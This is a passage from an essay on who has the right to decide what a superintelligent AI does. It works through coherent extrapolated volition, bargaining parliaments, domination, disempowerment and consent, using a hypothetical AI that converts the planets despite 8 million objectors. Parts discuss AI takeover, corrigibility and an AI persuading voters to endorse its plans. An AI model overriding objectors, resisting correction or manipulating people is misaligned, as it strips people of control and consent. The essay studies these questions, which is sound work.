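If extrapolation improves people as much as Yudkowsky hopes, it may not matter very much whose wishes the AI starts from. Habryka (2026) applies this argument to one ruler in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (CEV is short for coherent extrapolated volition). He thinks Putin has done terrible things, but he argues that autocrats do much of what they do to stay in power with the backing of a small circle of supporters, and that a ruler with everything he wanted would have no need to do it. He also argues that competition for power selects mostly for competence and only somewhat for cruelty. Rulers have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty like anyone else's, so he thinks that after long reflection most would probably want a universe full of flourishing people.

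The obvious worry is that a ruler would torture people. Habryka answers that a ruler who hated particular enemies could torment them on Earth, which would be terrible, but would have little reason to create trillions of new victims. He thinks a future shaped by a mind that shares no human concerns, or an empty future, would be worse. In the comments he put his confidence in Putin's case above 90 per cent.

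One commenter objected that some people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and that a zealot's wish for sinners to burn might survive his loss of belief in God. Habryka thought this rare and said that people who reflect tend to want true beliefs. The same commenter suggested that a thoroughly selfish ruler might not care to fill the galaxies and would instead keep a small court at his mercy, with about as much terror as happiness. Habryka replied that most people want children who have children of their own, which would eventually fill the cosmos. Others doubted that a ruler would reflect at all, since he might take the extra intelligence and lock in the values he already had.

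In the discussion under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a response on the same forum, one commenter guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are free of all pressure. The chance that whoever ended up in charge would be such a person might be about 10 per cent, the commenter thought, because such people seek power. The commenter also judged that, among hereditary rulers who had led fairly comfortable lives, about half had ruled well and the others had served the nobles around them. These guesses imply a large chance of disaster if one person decides everything.

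Another comment in that discussion raises a problem for every version of extrapolation. Someone who dislikes beer could train herself to enjoy it and be glad she did, or could leave it alone and miss nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and which one she reaches depends on where she starts. Similarly, an astronomer might come to love the simulation if she first spends a year in it, or become surer that she wants the real sky if she first spends the year at her telescope. The AI can't work out which of these versions of her to follow by imagining her with more knowledge and time. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is to leave the options open, which here means leaving the planets where they are.

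Even if Habryka is right, his argument doesn't show that the ruler has a right to decide. Everyone else would live under one man's wishes and be lucky that those wishes were kind, so the argument belongs with the view that good results are enough. Habryka still thinks broad representation matters, and he doesn't want to hand the future to whoever races for it fastest.

### Principles that people can see

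In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that designers should align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. People who disagree about religion or the good life could then still accept the principles, because they could accept the process. Gabriel and Keeling argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Such goals give too little guidance when several parties make competing claims, and they don't justify the system's conduct to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable.

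Gabriel and Keeling's approach differs from Yudkowsky's proposal mainly in what people can inspect. Someone who dislikes a principle can read it, ask for the reasons and argue with them. Yudkowsky guessed that it would harm people if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning, since they might stop working out their own philosophies. Under his proposal, the 8 million would learn that their wiser selves had accepted the conversion, but not why. Under Gabriel and Keeling's, they would at least be owed an explanation. But the fair process has to actually take place. If the AI only calculates what a fair process would have produced, the astronomer is in the same position as Dworkin's owner with his $100 painting.

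### A parliament that bargains over a lottery

A plain majority vote among extrapolated people would give small groups no protection, however much they cared. Arbital therefore adapts Bostrom's moral parliament so that delegates represent people instead of ethical theories. The delegates negotiate before they vote, and while negotiating they must assume that a lottery will decide, so that a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. In fact the proposal with the most votes wins. The false assumption gives every delegate something to bargain with. A few people who care deeply about animals, for instance, could give way on other matters in return for protections for animals that would be only a small burden on everyone else.

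The weakness in this design went unnoticed for years. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Suppose that one of 100 delegates represents a fanatic. The table gives the value of each outcome to each side.

| Outcome | Each of the other 99 | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody suffers | 0 | 0 |
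| Lesser punishment for certain | −5 | 5 |
| Worst punishment for certain | −1,000 | 100 |
| No deal: 1% chance of the worst | −10 | 1 |

Without a deal, each of the other delegates expects 0.01 × −1,000 = −10, so they prefer the lesser punishment, which is worth −5 to them. The fanatic expects 0.01 × 100 = 1 and also prefers the lesser punishment, which is worth 5 to the fanatic. All 100 delegates vote for it, and the AI punishes 99 people to please one. In an ordinary vote, the fanatic would have lost 99 to 1.

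The others could bargain for something milder, because the fanatic should accept anything worth more than 1 to him. But they would accept anything better than −10, and a worse threat would make them accept a worse outcome. If the AI could devise a punishment worth −1,000,000, they would accept an outcome worth almost −10,000 to each of them to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it. Cederborg argues that a superintelligence could always think of something worse.

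The same rule gives both the animal lovers and the fanatic their bargaining power. In his view, dropping the lottery assumption doesn't solve the problem, because any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### Preferences about other people

Cederborg traces the trouble to a person's lack of meaningful influence over which preferences about her an AI adopts when it does what a group wants. Billions of other people make that decision. He proposes that a preference about a person should count only if it is concern for her wellbeing or if she approves of the AI taking it into account. In the example, the fanatic's wish to see others punished would fail both tests, so he would have nothing to threaten them with and nobody would suffer.

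This rule works well against torture, where almost any reading of "about a person" gives the right answer. In the conversion case, the answer depends on the reading. On a narrow reading, a preference is about the astronomer only if it concerns her body or her life. The majority's wish to turn Jupiter into computers is then about Jupiter, so it counts in full and the rule does not protect her. On a wide reading, a preference is about everyone it would affect. The majority then needs her approval to convert Jupiter, but she also needs theirs to keep it, because keeping it would deprive other people of some of their simulated lives. Both wishes are excluded, and the AI has no preference left to act on.

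The phrase "concern for her wellbeing" is also a problem. A neighbour who sincerely wants the astronomer moved into the simulation for her own good passes the first test, so the astronomer loses the chance to refuse under the second. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls might claim to pass the first test too. The rule needs a standard of wellbeing that doesn't depend on what the person with the preference believes.

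Yudkowsky accepted the criticism of the parliament in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. He wrote that if 1 per cent of people would choose Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, the 1 per cent can take the whole future. With no deal, each other person expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give up Heaven entirely in exchange for being left alone. He called this more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to build such an AI, and that people of present abilities probably shouldn't try anyway. The article had already advised against building one as a first project and suggested starting with an AI limited to particular tasks.

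A reviewer of Cederborg's post agreed with him and thought the flaw would be clearer in a small example with five people, a cake and one sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence's goals would be tidy enough for this sort of analysis. If so, it would be just as hard to show that the AI was acting on anyone's agreement.

If the lottery is dropped, the bargaining needs another starting point, which determines who has to compensate whom. If the planets stay as they are until the delegates reach a unanimous deal, one astronomer can hold out against everyone else, but if the conversion goes ahead unless the delegates agree to stop it, she has nothing to bargain with.

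### The verdict on the conversion case

Some of the 8 million may object because of a mistake, such as thinking that physics in the simulation would be a sham or that the AI is lying about the offer. Under this view, the AI may go ahead if they would drop their objection once they knew the facts, even while they are still saying no. This is the view's most serious departure from ordinary consent, and Yudkowsky wouldn't allow one human to override another's objection in this way.

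Others may know all the facts and still want the real planets, as astronomers quite possibly would. The AI then can't claim that they would agree to the whole conversion, and has to look for a plan they would accept. How much they get depends on which version of the view the AI follows. In Harsanyi's version, people choose behind a veil with equal odds of being anyone, and those who want the real planets get no more than they would from an AI that adds up everyone's welfare. Under Scanlon's test, they have a good claim to at least the Earth.

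The parliament with a lottery gives a result in between. The objectors hold 0.1 per cent of the votes, so the others should be willing to give up as much as 0.1 per cent of their gain to remove the risk that nothing is converted. If gains are proportional to material, that is 0.1 per cent of the mass of the planets, or a little under half the mass of the Earth. Mars, Mercury and the Moon together have less than a fifth of the Earth's mass, so the 8 million objectors could keep all three. They couldn't keep the Earth as well unless they had something else to trade or enough of the other 7.992 billion people also wanted to keep it.

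## The view that those affected must have a real say

In the bargain over a lottery, the 8 million objectors could keep Mars, Mercury and the Moon without anyone having spoken to them. Someone who holds the third of the five answers would call that a good guess about what they want, but would deny that the AI had any right to act on it, because she thinks the people a decision affects must have actual influence on it. Who counts as affected is itself disputed. She can argue for her view from the limits of expertise, from equality or from freedom.

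### Knowing best

Critics of rule by experts could once object that no suitable experts existed. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule. As Rost points out, a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so the case against letting it rule has to rest on something else.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out the argument for rule by experts in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims, but the philosopher David Estlund denies the third. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls it the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people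 have never consented to their government.

Religion shows what is wrong with inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Suppose one religion is true and its followers know best about many things. If that gave them a right to rule, they could rule over everyone who mistakenly doubts them. Estlund thinks the doubt is enough to prevent this, because a justification for power has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, but crazy and vicious views don't, so a racist who objects to equal treatment has no veto.

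How much this helps the 8 million depends on what they doubt. If an AI had correctly forecast every earthquake for fifty years, doubting its earthquake forecasts might become as unreasonable as doubting a pocket calculator, and the objectors' doubts about those forecasts could then stop qualifying. But the case for the conversion also depends on how good a simulated life is compared with a physical one, and a reasonable person can deny that the AI, or anyone, is an expert on that.

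In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues separately that following an expert helps people only if it is easier to work out whom to obey and what the expert requires than to judge the matter themselves. In a divided society, he argues, citizens either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everyone. A single AI that outdid every human expert would weaken this argument, because people would no longer have rival experts to choose between.

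### Equal standing in a common world

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that the same laws and institutions shape the lives of people who live together. These people disagree about how to arrange them, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. When one group decides for the rest, the others have good reason to suspect that their interests count for less, even if the group is honest. Christiano therefore argues that institutions must not only treat people as equals but do so in a way people can see, as an equal vote does. An AI might treat everyone as equals, but Rost notes that people far less able than the AI might be unable to tell.

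Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), defends democracy as part of a society in which nobody is anyone else's inferior. On this view, a person who has more influence than others over the decisions that bind them all stands above them, however wisely he uses it. This is a powerful objection to a few people ruling through an AI. It is less clear what it implies about an AI that takes instructions from nobody, since everyone would then equally have no influence.

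Estlund similarly argues that if fairness were all that mattered about democracy, a coin toss would do as well as an election and cost much less. He concludes that democracy also needs some tendency to get things right. His model is the jury trial, where a jailer must keep a convicted man in prison even if the verdict was wrong, but only because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. An AI would be much better than a coin at getting things right, and perhaps better than a jury. So neither Kolodny's appeal to equality nor accuracy settles the case against an AI acting alone. The objection has to come from Christiano's demand that equality be visible, from Estlund's demand that power be acceptable to qualified doubters, or from freedom.

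### Kind masters

Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination is the version that people have applied most directly to AI. He says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can do it at will, without having to follow the interests and opinions of the person affected. A slave is therefore dominated even if an easy-going master never gives an order. Interference without domination is also possible. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a passenger who boards the Metro early and happens to take someone else's favourite seat, which spoils that person's plans but does them no injustice.

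Governments interfere with people all the time. Pettit argues that their power is compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively contest decisions that don't reflect their interests or ideas. They can do this through voting, courts, appeals and public argument.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to machines. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970: if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much of the work on AI safety aims to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow argues that a friendly one would still make people unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, lays the argument out in numbered steps, which come to this:

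1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Whatever can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that an AI's friendliness does not block step 4. A friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, and power exercised for people's good leaves them free only if they could resist it. Perhaps the AI would ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow grants this some force, but argues that citizens must be able to check a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and writers on superintelligence generally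 assume that nobody could overthrow one.

Its designers might instead guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas of liberty to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous, since it might misunderstand people's interests and have no way of correcting the mistake.

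Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He argues that people who lived at an AI's mercy would have every reason to humour it, as dogs humour their owners. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider researching AI at all. He allows that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards that prospect as a threat.

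### Replies to Sparrow

Luck points out that the same argument would show that people should want God not to exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere without anyone's control, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. People who would welcome such a God have to reject one of the argument's steps. Luck rejects the first, arguing that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it, and argues that this future would be better if an AI could step in. The political philosopher Anca Gheaus argues similarly that children can get adequate care only from parents who have some uncontrolled power over them.

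These examples show that domination can be worth the harm it does, but they do little to justify an AI converting the planets. Luck's AI stops people from committing an atrocity, while the 8 million aren't attacking anybody and want to go on looking at rocks and stars. Somebody also has to judge whether the AI is the right kind of dominator, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be.

Ian Carter and other defenders of a rival account reply more simply that freedom depends on what other people will actually prevent. A power that its holder will certainly never use takes no options away. If they are right, a guarantee of friendliness is all an astronomer needs to be free, and she may well care more about still having Jupiter than about whether she has it by right. The disagreement is over whether being at someone's mercy is bad in itself or only because that person might stop being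 merciful. Being at the mercy of human masters nearly always carries that risk, so experience of them is a poor guide to an AI whose goodwill could not fail.

### Losing control without losing a good life

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several ways AI might disempower people. He defines domination as illegitimate power over what people do. A basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play does not disempower them, because they have agreed to it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

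Bales imagines AI systems that leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People might live very well and still have no say in nearly everything that happened. He leaves open how bad this would be. If the AI systems had moral status and there were a great many of them, their larger influence might even be just once they existed, but that wouldn't make it wise to create them.

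An AI could disempower people without giving them orders. Bales argues that a system has a motive to control people if it can use their labour or has reason to fear them. A weak system couldn't control them, and a very strong one might not need to. But a strong system could still disempower them by using up the materials they depend on. The AI in the conversion case is like this. It would leave 7.992 billion people better able to live the lives they want and the other 8 million less able, but it would disenfranchise all 8 billion, including those delighted with the result. Bales thinks the arguments that AI will disempower people on this scale are still speculative.

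### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost asks whether better institutions could restore people's say, and he makes the case as favourable to the AI as he can. He imagines a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do a limited job, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that states keep a treaty. Ordinary governments keep every other power. People can override, suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically. He compares this arrangement to existing bodies whose members know more than their supervisors.

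| Test | Existing example | What goes wrong with a superintelligence | What a repair would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can people assess the reasons for decisions? | A court's use of a secret sentencing program that a statistician could have followed | People may not be able to follow the reasons even with full access | New theory |
| Accountability: must it answer for its conduct? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations or trace its effects | Better technology |
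| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had six-month terms | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Better technology |
| Non-domination: can people contest its decisions? | The European Commission | People may have the formal power to override it and be unable to use it | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | It can always show that it would do the job better | Better design |
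| Resilience: does the system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one agent | Better design |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural because they would remain however engineers built the AI. Accountability and corrigibility depend more on technical progress, though he is unsure about both.

One check on a central bank can make up for another. If the published minutes are vague, legislators may still question the bank sharply, because they have staff economists and can see whether inflation is on target. Even if an AI published everything and answered every question, its overseers would still have to judge whether the answers were good.

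Not all existing checks are strong either. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU regulation on the right to take collective action, the first time enough had objected to force a review. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said it had done so because member governments didn't support it. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus gave up power after sixteen days in 458 BC, in a society that expected him to. Such expectations would not constrain a superintelligence unless its makers had built it to respond to them.

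Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory because existing accounts of both assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. Rawls held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. An AI's reasons might be opaque only because researchers lack the tools to read them, and better tools would solve that. But they might also involve thinking that no human could follow, unlike a 200-page court judgment, which a patient reader can get through. If the AI governs better than people precisely because it can think in ways they can't, forcing it to reason as they do would remove that advantage. The republican remedy for domination, which is usually to narrow an institution's mandate or replace its officials, fails in a similar way. If the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, changing the rules doesn't close the gap.

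He may overstate the first problem. People can often check an answer they could never have found themselves, such as the solution to a sudoku. An AI might therefore have to propose only plans whose merits people could check, though checking would be easier for a plan to build a bridge than for one to rebuild the Solar System.

### Judging an AI by its results

An instrumentalist would say that people needn't understand the AI's reasoning if its results are good. Raz's account of authority, which also rests on performance, may seem to allow the same. Rost calls this the strongest defence of AI government but argues that it runs into a regress. To rely on results, people must be able to evaluate them independently, which requires good measures. To know whether a measure is good, they must understand how it relates to what they really care about. The AI understands this better than they do,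 so they have to ask it whether they should be satisfied with its results.

Suppose that people in the simulation rate their lives at 9.8 out of 10. Either their lives are excellent or the simulation makes people give high ratings, and the AI that built it is best placed to judge which is true. The people inside couldn't compare their lives with those of people who had stayed outside, because nobody would have.

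The regress is less serious for modest tasks, because people can tell for themselves whether they are in pain or whether the trains run. Rost accepts something like this when he suggests limiting an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and using several AIs to check one another. His suggestion would rule out letting one AI decide about all the planets.

Rost's tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a critic could say that a ruler defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results. That shows the tests can tell human institutions apart, but not that they are fair to something so unlike a human institution. His better answer is that each failure may reveal a gap in the theory as well as a fault in the AI. This is one author's argument. Rost declares that he directs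 an organisation that studies the subject, and his paper seems to have drawn no published criticism yet.

### How present arrangements do

A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applies the same tests to six existing arrangements, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The American medical device regulator is strong on accountability and corrigibility because it can recall a product. Britain's AI Security Institute fails on corrigibility because it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments do worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience. The companies write the rules, judge whether they have kept them, and can change them without asking anybody.

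Rost made all 36 ratings himself and says other analysts might differ. He also can't tell whether the commitments are weak because the AI is so capable or because they are voluntary. The second explanation is at least as likely and more hopeful, since a legislature could give a regulator the power to block a release.

According to Rost, Han sorts arrangements by whether the process is democratic and whether the decisions are binding, and finds the most pressing problems where decisions bind people who had no democratic part in them. The conversion would be an extreme example. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Eva Erman and Markus Furendal's argument that global rules for AI can be democratically legitimate only if the process of making them is open to democratic influence. On their view, it also matters what kind of body makes the rules and where its authority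 comes from, so a committee of companies and a treaty organisation might have different rights to make the same rule.

The same question arises on a smaller scale over who gets a say in an AI's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether the people who choose those values coerce users who don't share them. For instance, an AI might refuse to put gendered wording in someone's email. If this is coercion, whoever set the rule is coercing the user, and the AI only carries out the rule. Whether it is coercion depends on the circumstances, presumably including whether the user could switch to another AI. In the conversion case, there would be no other AI to switch to.

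### The case against insisting on a say

One person would have almost no say in a decision put to everyone. If all 8 billion people voted, and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance that a particular vote decided the result would be about √(2/(π*n*)), where *n* is the number of voters. That is 1 in 112,000, and it is the best case. If each voter were 50.1 per cent likely to favour one side, the chance would have nearly 7,000 zeros after the decimal point. Someone might therefore reasonably prefer an AI that listened to her over a vote.

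But people usually combine their votes. On the same assumption of evenly split voters, the two sides would usually differ by fewer than 200,000 votes, so 8 million people voting together would decide the result. They would lose a vote on the conversion by 999 to 1, but they could trade their support on other questions for the Earth. This works only if there are other questions to vote on, and there might be few after the conversion.

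In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses*, and said that he had never denied that some bosses can be legitimate. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The 8 million might agree with Caplan, much as Arneson's Catholics might prefer a fair-minded leader to a permanent majority.

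The philosopher Thomas Simpson has turned this point against Pettit. If the mere power to interfere is domination, then the people as a whole dominate each person, because they could always unite against her and nothing above them could stop it. So either nobody has ever been free, or the power to interfere isn't domination when its use is unlikely enough. In the second case, a reliably friendly AI may not dominate anyone either. Pettit's defenders can reply that a crowd would first have to organise, while an AI could act at once. That is a real difference, but only one of degree.

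Another question is whether voters are competent to decide. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Caplan's blog Bet On It, praises the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to the charge of the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring a right to rule from expertise. Brennan claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that expertise qualifies them. His argument would justify taking power away from an ignorant majority, but not giving it to the AI. If nobody had the right to decide what to do with the planets, they would be left as they are.

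A capable AI could also win any vote it held. Bales notes that one way to exercise power is to shape what people believe and want, and this would leave their votes formally untouched. If Bostrom's "super-persuader" existed, a referendum on the conversion might reflect only what the AI wanted. This is a serious problem for the view, but it doesn't justify letting the AI decide alone, because any AI that could talk people into voting for the conversion could also talk them into being satisfied with it afterwards.

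### The verdict on the conversion case

On this view, an AI has no right to convert the planets without asking the people affected, even if it counts everyone correctly and predicts that nearly everyone would agree. If it does, it wrongs the 7.992 billion who gain as well as the 8 million who lose, because it leaves all of them out of the decision.

Whether the AI could put this right by holding a vote depends on why people need a say. For Estlund, an open debate and an honest worldwide vote might be enough. For Sparrow, people would still be the AI's pets, because it could ignore the vote. If he is right, people need their say earlier, during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems overtake people in ability. During that period, a vote against building such a system can still stop it.

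Suppose the vote is real, and the 8 million make their case and lose. Estlund describes a man who owes an unjustly high tax under a law passed after a debate that aired and answered his objections. Estlund thinks the law still binds the man, within limits he doesn't specify, though he assumes that the tax leaves the man a decent life. The objectors would have more than a decent life in the simulation, so they may be bound too. Christiano's view gives them a little more protection, because he thinks a democracy loses some of its authority over a minority that always loses. The 8 million would lose only once, but they could never reopen the question.

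A hearing could still change the result. Sparing the Earth would reduce each other person's gain by about a 450th, and many people who would never have thought of sparing it might agree if an astronomer asked them. But if they listened to her and still voted to convert everything, this view would give her no power to stop them.

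## The view that nobody may be put at risk without consent

An astronomer who argued her case and lost the vote could still save the planets if the AI needed her permission. On the fourth answer, the AI does need her permission for anything that puts her at serious risk, however good the likely result and however many other people want it. If she refuses, the AI may not go ahead, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses.

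### Who asks for consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to rise. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. Unlike the driver, Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

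The strict view fits most naturally with libertarianism, which holds that people may do as they like so long as they respect each other's rights. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the adage that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. It then gives the example of a neighbour's factory that gives off lead dust, threatening your child's health. A libertarian can object to the dust, though stopping it without a state could lead to your mercenaries fighting the factory owner's.

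Campaigners against superintelligence mostly ask for something weaker than everyone's consent. The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories, more than 133,000 by Rost's count, want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". A large majority could supply the buy-in while 8 million people still objected. The scientific condition also goes beyond consent, since it would block a launch that the public accepted but scientists thought dangerous.

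In the press release, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity "if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), but its poll covered only Americans. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI should remain a tool under human control for now. He allows that people may one day choose to build more independent systems, but he thinks "humanity as a whole" should make such an irreversible decision deliberately. Humanity as a whole could presumably make that decision even if some people disagreed.

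In the online *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development because they believe the technology would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, they argue that any country that understood this would sign a treaty out of fear for its own people. Consent hardly matters to that argument, because almost nobody would agree to certain death, and anyone who did would have no right to impose it on others.

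Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* describes companies building the technology without "the permission or consent of the people" as a form of tyranny. It compares their chief executives to the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto who announces that his new compound might blow up and kill everyone in North America, and whom the authorities would arrest. According to the essay, Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let people across the world elect representatives to a new governing board, because he would resent others deciding for him if he weren't involved. OpenAI created no such board. Elections would give people a say, but anyone who objected to the risk could still be outvoted, whereas the strict view that nobody may be put at risk without consent gives each person a veto.

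### One operation on 8 billion patients

The patient in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has advanced heart disease and must choose between a bypass operation he might not survive and perhaps a few more months of life. Bostrom says his choice should depend on things such as how much risk he can tolerate, how much he cares about later years, whether a better surgeon may become available, and how much better he would feel after the operation. Two patients with the same illness could reasonably choose differently, which is a good reason to let each of them decide.

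A hospital can operate on one patient and not the next, but launching a superintelligence would affect everyone. Suppose a surgeon had a procedure that could only be performed on a whole ward at once, and either everyone would recover or everyone would die. Nine of the ten patients have failing hearts and accept a one-in-five chance of death. The tenth has only a broken wrist and refuses. No hospital would let the surgeon go ahead, even though nine patients had agreed.

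Bostrom could reply that the tenth patient is dying too, since ageing will kill her in fifty years or so. That affects whether the operation would be good for her, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for her.

### What valid consent takes

Medical consent is valid only if the patient knows what she is agreeing to, agrees freely, is competent to decide, and can change her mind. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University gives a similar list for technology in Dazed's *Are we in a tech consent crisis?*, saying that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". She thinks the usual consent forms fail at least a couple of these tests.

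**Information.** A heart surgeon can quote death rates from thousands of earlier operations. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and Häggström says there are no reliable estimates of the risk, though he puts it well into double-digit percentages. This needn't rule out consent, because people volunteer for the first trial of a drug knowing that its dangers are unknown, but someone does have to tell them that.

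A worse difficulty is that it may be impossible to describe to people what the AI would do. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies in order to kill more. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they had no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another, the humans are allowed to act only in ways the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die out.

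Conitzer is writing about instructions, but permission has the same problem. An ant can't agree to an antifungal treatment. If an AI may do only what people understand well enough to permit, they will miss cures they would have been very glad to have, but if it may do more, their consent doesn't cover what it does. Patients sign forms that let a surgeon deal with whatever she finds, but surgeons know roughly what they might find. Conitzer assumes an AI as far above people as people are above ants, though he suspects that many researchers have something more modest in mind. The conversion is easy enough to describe, but it is harder to describe what a person would be like after a thousand years inside it.

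Consent gives permission only if it is free. A heart patient who agrees to surgery because he will otherwise die still consents freely, since the surgeon didn't cause the disease. A robber's victim also agrees in order to stay alive, but his consent isn't free, because the robber made the threat. A developer who says "accept my AI, or a rival will launch a worse one" is somewhere in between, because the rival would launch the worse AI but the developer is contributing to the race. An AI that announced it would dismantle the planets in any case, and then asked who wanted a place in the simulation, would be much closer to the robber. Nearly all 8 billion people would accept, but their acceptance wouldn't give the AI permission.

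Many people are not competent to consent. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Parents can consent to a child's heart operation, but they have much less authority over an irreversible step, such as the conversion, that could wait until the child is old enough to choose. Some adults with dementia will never be able to decide for themselves. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore need guardians to decide for at least 2 billion people before it could be applied.

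**Withdrawal.** A patient can't withdraw consent to an appendectomy once her appendix is out, and nobody thinks this makes the operation wrong, as long as she was free to change her mind until the surgeon started. Continuing power is different. An essay from the Prindle Institute describes someone who tells an AI assistant to cancel a contractor's visit. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the work order has already gone out. The essay argues that a tool that keeps the original instruction and ignores the cancellation turns ordinary consent into "a lasting grant of power".

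People would agree to a launch once, as with the appendix operation. The system would then go on making decisions, as the contractor does, and people could no longer stop them. An AI could give people more chances to withdraw their consent by converting one planet at a time and asking again before the next. People who changed their minds after Mars was converted could then keep Saturn as it is, but they could not get Mars back.

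### Silence, and refusals that may not count

Most people who ask for consent mean express consent, which a person gives in words or by some clear sign. Tacit consent is inferred from what a person does. The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) considers the objection that people consent to AI by using it. She sides with the Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all, and applies it to superintelligence, nuclear weapons and messages that might bring aliens here. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has at most consented to the chatbot, not to superintelligence.

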